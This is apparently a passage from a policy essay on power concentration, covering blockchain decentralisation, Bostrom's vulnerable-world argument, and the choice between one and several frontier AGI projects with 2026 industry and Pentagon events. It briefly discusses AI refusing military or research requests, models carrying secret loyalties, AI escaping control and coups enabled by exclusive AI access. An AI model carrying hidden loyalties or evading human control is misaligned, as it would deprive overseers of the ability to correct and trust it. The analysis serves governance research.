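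Geth's falling share shows that a community can reverse concentration without a law. Developers and large operators campaigned for years to persuade validators to switch, warning that those using a majority program could lose their deposits if it failed. Switching was free and the programs were nearly interchangeable, which is seldom true of cloud companies' services.

Block building became concentrated because it rewards skill and speed. The order of transactions in a block is worth money to traders, so most validators propose blocks assembled by specialists, who pay them to do so. The specialists deliver blocks through intermediaries called relays. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where money came from. By November, about 79% of new blocks came through relays that excluded Tornado Cash transactions.

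The transactions still got through. If 21% of blocks are open to a transaction, it waits about five blocks on average (1 ÷ 0.21), or roughly a minute. If 95% of blocks had excluded it, the average wait would have been four minutes. As long as some independent builders remain, others who leave transactions out of their own blocks can only delay them, whereas Egypt could cut off most of its population with orders to a few companies. An American appeals court ruled against the sanctions in November 2024, and the Treasury lifted them the following March.

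### Counting the points to capture

The Nakamoto coefficient, which the entrepreneurs Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed in 2017, is the smallest number of parties that would have to act together to take over a system. To find it, one adds up the parties' shares, from the largest down, until the total passes the threshold for control. Srinivasan and Lee advised doing this for each part of the system and taking the lowest result, because an attacker will choose the weakest part.

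Suppose the five largest organisations in a system like Ethereum hold 24%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 5% of the deposits. The two largest together hold more than a third, so the coefficient for stopping blocks from becoming final is 2. It takes all five to exceed half, so the coefficient for a majority is 5. If more than half of the validators run the same program, the coefficient for software is 1.

These numbers depend on what counts as a party. Lido is a pool that passes deposits on to dozens of separate operators. If its 24% is counted as 30 operators with 0.8% each, the other four large organisations and six of Lido's operators would have to act together to stop blocks from becoming final, so the coefficient rises from 2 to 10. In his essay, Buterin similarly considers Lido less dangerous than a company of its size, because its operators are independent and depositors can resist its decisions,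 but he still doesn't want it to control most of the deposits.

Whether 2 or 10 is more accurate depends on who can give the operators orders. Lido is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of a special token vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes how a few holders tend to own most of the tokens in such organisations and how few of the others vote. Many DAOs also hold votes on a central website and record only the result on the blockchain, so members rely on somebody to implement it.

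Since 2025 Lido's depositors have had a partial veto. They can delay a decision if enough of them object, and if the objectors hold 10% of deposits, no decision takes effect until they have withdrawn their money. This lets depositors leave before harm occurs, which is a stronger power than leaving afterwards, as in the model of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. It still depends on depositors noticing a bad decision in time.

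The coefficient also doesn't measure whether operators are independent. Ten operators in ten countries count the same as ten that all rent machines from Amazon in Virginia, although one court order or one fault could stop all those in Virginia. A high coefficient therefore proves little, although a low one is a good warning of concentration.

### The case against dispersal

Forced diffusion could be disastrous if dangerous technology spreads along with useful technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this objection its strongest form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which help, and grey ones, which both help and harm. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

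Bostrom's example is nuclear weapons. They need rare material and a large industrial effort, but nobody knew this before physicists had done the research. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one in a kitchen from sand, glass and metal. The risk would be high even if most people would never do it. If a million people had the ability and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10% a year and 63% over a decade.

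The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. By this he means that states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, that no body can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between states, and that among billions of people, almost any goal will appeal to someone. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, but he argues that only luck has kept us from drawing one, since nobody checks in advance.

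Bostrom also describes inventions whose danger comes from conflict between powerful states rather than from angry individuals. If a state can safely destroy its rival by striking first, each government has a reason to attack out of fear. Each new rival is then another potential attacker. Of Bostrom's scenarios, this is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that rivals will keep a leader in check.

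Bostrom considers two remedies. One is very effective policing, which in the extreme could mean that everybody wears a device that records them constantly. The other is a world authority strong enough to restrain states. He acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse both. They would also create the central point of control that the other safeguards in this field try to avoid.

### Defensive acceleration

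Buterin's reply is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he first set out in 2023. The d can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He proposes to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, so that dispersed power becomes acceptably safe. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that slow the spread of viruses indoors, early detection of new diseases in waste water, and software that can be mathematically proven safe. He compares such technologies to the mountains that helped Switzerland stay independent.

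In the kitchen-bomb example, a defence that stops nine out of ten attacks cuts the chance of a successful one in a decade from 63% to about 10%. But if diffusion also gives ten times as many people the ability to attack, the chance goes back to 63%. To reduce the risk, defence has to improve faster than the number of potential attackers grows, which isn't guaranteed.

Speed is another difficulty. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Air filters would avoid this delay because they work against new viruses, but someone has to install them in millions of buildings first. As with offline fallbacks for computers, owners will install too few unless a government requires or subsidises them, so defensive technology that is decentralised in use can still need a central authority to spread it.

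Some weapons have no good defence. Seventy years of work on missile defence have not made a large nuclear attack survivable, and filters do nothing to stop a government that expects to win by striking first. Buterin's reply is strong for pandemics and software, where cheap protection exists, but weak for the type of invention Bostrom fears most.

Buterin partly accepts this. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested that, as a last resort, governments might cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The signature would work for every chip or for none, so the signatories could not switch off only one country's machines. That makes his version much harder to abuse than an ordinary off-switch, although any one of the three bodies could still stop all large-scale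 AI by refusing to sign.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) proposes a middle course between dispersal and control. Users would have to prove who and where they are to access the most dangerous AI capabilities, much as drivers need a licence, and everything else would remain open to all. This suits models that run on a company's servers, but not models whose weights are published. Whoever decided which capabilities were too dangerous to leave open would also hold considerable power.

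### Who coordinates a decentralised order

In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers criticises proposals to replace large AI companies with small models that communities own and govern. He argues that somebody would still have to pay for the computers, set the standards that let the models work together, and settle disputes between communities. The communities lack the money, skills and legal authority to do this. It is also unclear who belongs to such a community, and the people who attend its meetings are often activists and professionals rather than a representative sample.

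Chalmers draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom rather than concluding that one authority should take over. Ostrom studied how fishers, farmers and herders managed shared resources. Many of their arrangements failed, but some lasted for centuries. In those that lasted, the people who used a resource made the rules and watched one another, and the rules were enforced in several overlapping ways, so a single failure did not ruin the whole arrangement.

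They also had layers, as in eastern Spain, where associations of farmers share out the water in each canal. A tribunal above them settles disputes between communities but does not replace the associations. It has met outside Valencia Cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries. Chalmers would let professional bodies decide most questions about AI in their own fields, with doctors, for example, handling its role in cancer treatment. States, acting alone or together, would form a higher layer responsible for securing frontier weights and limiting dangerous capabilities. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, calls this bounded decentralisation.

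Under this arrangement, an AI company must satisfy many institutions. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify a practice that uses an unsafe tool, an insurer can charge the practice more, and a public buyer can choose a different tool. None of them needs a new law to do this, and the company cannot win them all over by capturing one regulator.

A reader of the essay objects that professionals may also reject a good tool to protect their jobs, as taxi drivers might with self-driving cars. The fishers Ostrom studied lost their own livelihood if they managed the fishery badly, but when a profession bans a useful tool, much of the harm falls on its customers. This is a reason to have several bodies judge the same tool, so that patients or passengers can turn to another body if one rejects it.

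Chalmers concedes a larger limit, that no number of such institutions can end the concentration of frontier AI development. The institutions have influence because a company wants to sell to their members. If the company kept its best model for its own use, hospitals and insurers could not put pressure on it by refusing to buy, and only the higher layer could intervene. The tribunal in Valencia can do its job because it does not own the water, but a government that both supervised frontier AI and ran the leading project would lack that independence.

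## One frontier AI project or several

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set records on Epoch AI's capability index since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The US government could merge the three companies' work into one project, or several governments could build a joint project and forbid anyone else to compete with it. Either plan would replace a few rivals with a single point of control.

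*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who both worked on the coup report, examines the first plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, but they think nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

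### The case for one project

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, so a thief needs to break into only one of the projects that have a frontier model. If three projects each have an independent 20% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one loses them is 49%. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on defending them, and probably the help of American intelligence agencies.

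One project would also have less reason to rush, which is probably the best argument for a merger. A company that stops to fix a safety problem may soon lose its lead, because the typical leading model stays in front for only about seven weeks. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. If this gap persisted, a single Western project could pause for months and still be ahead.

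Another argument treats each project that builds AGI as another draw from Bostrom's urn. If three projects each have an independent 5% chance of building a system that nobody can control, the chance that at least one of them will is 14%. However, frontier companies use similar methods, so their mistakes may not be independent, in which case three projects may be little riskier than one.

Finally, a single project would be easier to supervise. Inspectors would have only one organisation's records to read, and the project could pause without needing competitors to agree.

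The philosopher William MacAskill favours an international version of this plan. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he writes that most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The monopoly would give the project's members time to slow down and make their systems safe. MacAskill is not confident in all the details. He takes the danger of concentrated power as seriously as many opponents of a merger do.

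### The case for several

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would bring these benefits. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to let it pause. A merged project would also be a more valuable target for spies. In the example above, it is safer than three separate projects only if its chance of losing the weights stays below 49%. The government could instead require strong security at every company and help provide it.

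One argument for having several projects is that competitors protect the public. They have the expertise to recognise misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. Competition also pushes them to sell their best models, so customers and other companies have capable AI of their own. Several companies are harder for one government to absorb, partly because a single president would have to work closely with all of them.

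Having more projects therefore raises some risks and lowers others. A theft or accident at a single project is enough to cause harm, so each extra project adds risk. A group that uses one project to seize power must also overcome the others, so extra projects reduce that risk if they notice in time and can resist. Which danger seems greater depends largely on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of such a disaster below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They accept that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion.

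OpenAI can test the Claude models that Anthropic sells, but it can't test the models Anthropic hasn't released or examine the weights of any Anthropic model. An employee or outside inspector would therefore be more likely than a competitor to expose a plot to seize power that relied on an unreleased model.

A central project could copy some of these protections. Private companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson object that somebody could abolish these rules later. A monopoly would then be free to stop selling, whereas a company that needs customers has to keep selling with or without such rules.

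### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the capability index for 352 days. Epoch AI found that 17 more models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, each for less than 100 days. A newer Epoch AI table differs slightly and puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead from 9 June 2026. None of the July 2026 releases in that table, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, overtook Fable 5.

The median of seven weeks makes the contest look more open than it was. In the newer table, eight of the 17 changes at the top replaced one OpenAI model with another. Adding up how long each company was ahead gives this picture for the 831 days between the end of GPT-4's lead and the release of Fable 5:

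| Company | Days in the lead | Share of the time | Longest unbroken lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% | 216 days |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% | 84 days |
| Google | 39 | 5% | 23 days |

OpenAI's longest run in the lead lasted about seven months, but its rivals were often close behind, and many of the differences are too small to be reliable. For example, Fable 5 scores 162.5 and the OpenAI model before it scores 161.7, each with a margin of error of about three points.

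Public rankings can also miss a private lead. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, the model that took over AISI's simulated company network, to about 50 partners because of its skill at cyber attacks. The index's list of record holders does not include Mythos Preview. About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it describes as a model of the same class, to the public.

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, points out that OpenAI might have used its 2023 lead and its enormous number of users to keep pulling further ahead, but that this did not happen. His example is good evidence about research that people do with some help from AI, but weaker evidence about research that AI does itself.

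### How the contest could end

A short lag matters more once AI speeds up research, and the gap between the leader's models and a rival's keeps widening if research keeps getting faster. Suppose AI takes over the leading company's research and makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. The improved AI makes the next year's worth in three months, the next in six weeks, and so on. A rival that starts the same process seven weeks later falls further behind as both speed up.

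| Progress the leader has made, in years at the old pace | Gap to the rival, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 |

The rival is never more than seven weeks behind, yet the difference between the two companies' models keeps growing. Real research would not keep doubling in speed like this, because experiments need chips and some take time. If these limits soon slowed the leader, the rival would catch up again. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the opposite extreme, in which the explosion of progress is so large that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government without anyone planning it.

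The contest could also end because frontier models become too expensive. Hadshar and Davidson reason that a second project can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. If customers spend $50 billion a year and training costs $20 billion, two companies can each earn $25 billion and make a profit. If training costs $30 billion, only one company can profit. They think rising costs will probably lead to fewer projects, though not necessarily to one, because competition also produces new ideas and the law discourages monopolies.

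### Rivals with shared investors and one government

Companies that compete for customers may still depend on the same investors and suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, and the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic, invests in it, and supplies some of its chips. These stakes don't let the investors run Anthropic's research. But a company that needs billions of dollars every year for its next model has to care what its investors think, and an investor in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other.

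Selling shares to the public spreads ownership more widely. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the most any company had raised this way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Small shareholders can sell if they dislike what the company does, but they are rarely organised enough to stop it.

All three leading companies are also subject to American law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One department's decision had made the world's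 highest-scoring public model unavailable to everyone for 18 days.

The threat of such controls can be enough to make a developer cut off a customer. Officials had considered them before because they were worried about a South Korean telecoms company that had access to Mythos. They held off after Anthropic revoked that company's access, according to a press report republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. A customer abroad could have turned to OpenAI or Google during those weeks, but the same department could have given those developers the same order. Chinese open-weight models, about four months behind the frontier, were the only close substitutes outside the department's reach.

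### Racing in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Leads have usually lasted weeks, so that condition will rarely hold. This is a strong example for supporters of a single project, because a company founded to make AI safe concluded that it should not stop while its competitors continued.

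Seven months later, the companies began to discuss a joint slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

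Altman's promise is a small example of what Hadshar and Davidson call a race to the top, in which companies compete to look responsible. But both companies committed only to letting in evaluators, which takes little time. A joint limit on speed would delay them far more, and one company that refused to join could overtake the rest. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law unless the government approves the agreement.

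On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the White House calls superintelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the accord. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on the pace of development.

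The year's events support the claim that competition weakens a promise one company makes alone, but they don't show that a merger is necessary. A law that made every frontier company pause under the same conditions would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise while leaving the companies otherwise independent. Such a law would not bind China, but neither would an American merger.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

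The US Defense Department had several AI suppliers in 2026, including Anthropic. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign enemies, and said military contractors could do no business with it.

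By 1 May, Google, xAI and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for the department's classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. The military still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November a senior Pentagon official said the department no longer used Claude for war activities or for anything else Anthropic refused to allow.

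A government that needs only one supplier to carry out an improper order benefits from having many to ask. Suppose each supplier independently has an 80% chance of refusing. With one supplier, the government fails 80% of the time, but with nine, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 13%. Having several suppliers can still protect against a secret loyalty in one company's models, but it does little to stop a customer who is looking for the most obedient supplier.

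Competition did protect Anthropic. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than half a per cent of a year's sales at the rate it reached in May, which was more than $47 billion a year. Claude also became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. A company whose only customer was the government could not have refused so safely. But Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

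The courts only partly restrained the government. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two legal designations and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called the designation unlawful retaliation. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but barred it from using the dispute to punish the company's unrelated business.

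In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a battle. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates.

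This worry is serious, because a company that could direct an army's AI would itself be dangerous. But the ruling also gives other developers a reason to drop their safeguards. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

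In this dispute, having several suppliers made it safe for one to refuse the government's demands, but also made it easy for the government to replace that supplier. The refusal still made the disagreement public, which gave Congress and voters a chance to respond. If Congress wants to rule out mass surveillance by AI, it has to pass a law that also binds the suppliers willing to help with it.

### A network of laboratories

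In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a design between a single project and open competition. Democratic countries would fund several non-profit laboratories to study how to make AI safe and how to defend against dangerous AI that others might build. The laboratories would cooperate under the supervision of several governments. Bengio wanted several laboratories to avoid a single point of failure. If one lost control of its AI, or its managers tried to misuse it, the others could help to stop them.

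The government of a laboratory's host country is the most likely to seize it, since it can send police to the building, replace the directors or forbid the staff to talk to colleagues abroad. The other laboratories could resist only if they had enough computing power. If the network's chips were distributed as the world's are now, about three quarters would be in the United States, and whoever seized the American laboratory would have three times as much computing power as all the others together. To prevent this, the network's founders would have to put a large share of the chips in other countries.

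If the laboratories share everything, one spy or disloyal employee can copy all their work without seizing a building, and an error in a shared model affects every site. If they share little, they are more independent but repeat each other's work and may fall behind the companies. Sharing test results and defensive methods while keeping model weights separate would be a sensible compromise.

### A body modelled on Intelsat

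MacAskill bases his international project on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. The Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, are more common historical models for an AGI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat fits better because companies and ordinary customers will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

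A small group of democracies would found the AGI project, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside it. Votes would depend on how much each member had invested, and the United States would hold 52%. How much this arrangement protects the other members depends on how many votes a decision needs.

| Voting rule | Largest member's votes | Votes needed | Votes it needs from others |
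|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1964, major decisions | 61% | 73.5% | 12.5% |
| Intelsat from 1973, main rule | At most 40% | Two thirds, from at least four members of the board | About 27% |
| AGI project, simple majority | 52% | More than 50% | None |
| AGI project, if it required two thirds | 52% | Two thirds | About 15% |

Under simple-majority voting, the American president could lawfully capture the project by telling his representative how to vote. Under a two-thirds rule, he would need support from other members, but he could still block any decision, including one to restrain the United States. Only Intelsat's 1973 rules let the other members overrule the largest one, because a proposal could also pass if all but three members of the board supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States accepted that rule for satellites, but it would be much harder to persuade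 it to do so for AGI.

Members' votes also matter less than who physically controls the data centres. If the data centres were in Texas, American soldiers could occupy them whatever the board decided. MacAskill therefore wants the members to divide control over the chips and the model weights, so that no country can use the best model alone. This makes a seizure harder, but it may also let one member stop the whole project by withdrawing in a crisis.

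Intelsat's history shows how such a monopoly can end. The Soviet Union did not join, and in 1971 it set up its own organisation, Intersputnik. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate American satellite systems were in the national interest, and a private competitor launched its first satellite four years later. The United States, Intelsat's largest member, had helped to create the monopoly and abandoned it when it no longer suited American policy. A country that left an AGI project with a copy of the latest model would take much more with it than the United States took from Intelsat.

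### Sharing what the leader has

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a central project unless other risks make it necessary, and to protect any such project against coups from the start. Whether there is one project or several, they want developers to tell outsiders what their systems can do, let independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful AI with several independent groups. These measures are meant to stop anyone from using exclusive access to stage a coup.

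Hadshar and Davidson suggest a more precise rule. A leading developer would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) as its best one. At the growth rates in the coup report, effective compute rises about 7.5-fold a year, so a tenfold difference represents about 14 months of progress. If progress became nine times faster, the same difference would represent less than seven weeks. The rule therefore limits the gap in ability even when research accelerates, whereas a fixed delay, such as publishing each model after a year, would let the gap grow.

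The leader's executives are best able to defeat this rule, by not declaring their best model. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the models they declared with the chips and electricity they used. The rule would also put powerful model weights in more places, increasing the risk of theft that supporters of a single project want to reduce.

In another of their designs, a central project would do the expensive first stage of training and test the result for safety, and several companies would then adapt the model and sell it. Customers could choose among the companies and would have little contact with the project. But all the companies would start from the same model, so somebody who planted a secret loyalty in it could reach every company's customers at once, unless the companies could find and remove it.

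A milder version keeps the companies separate but requires them to get a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a much more capable model. This could stop a race without a merger. But the body would be a chokepoint. A president who appointed its members could have them approve only the companies that did as he asked, and a leading company with friends among the members could have its rivals' applications delayed. Fixed terms for members, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would make both abuses harder.

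In all of these designs, a parliament that uses a frontier model to check the government's budget or its orders to officials needs its own copy of the weights. If it had only an ordinary account with a central project, the project's director could close that account at the start of a coup.
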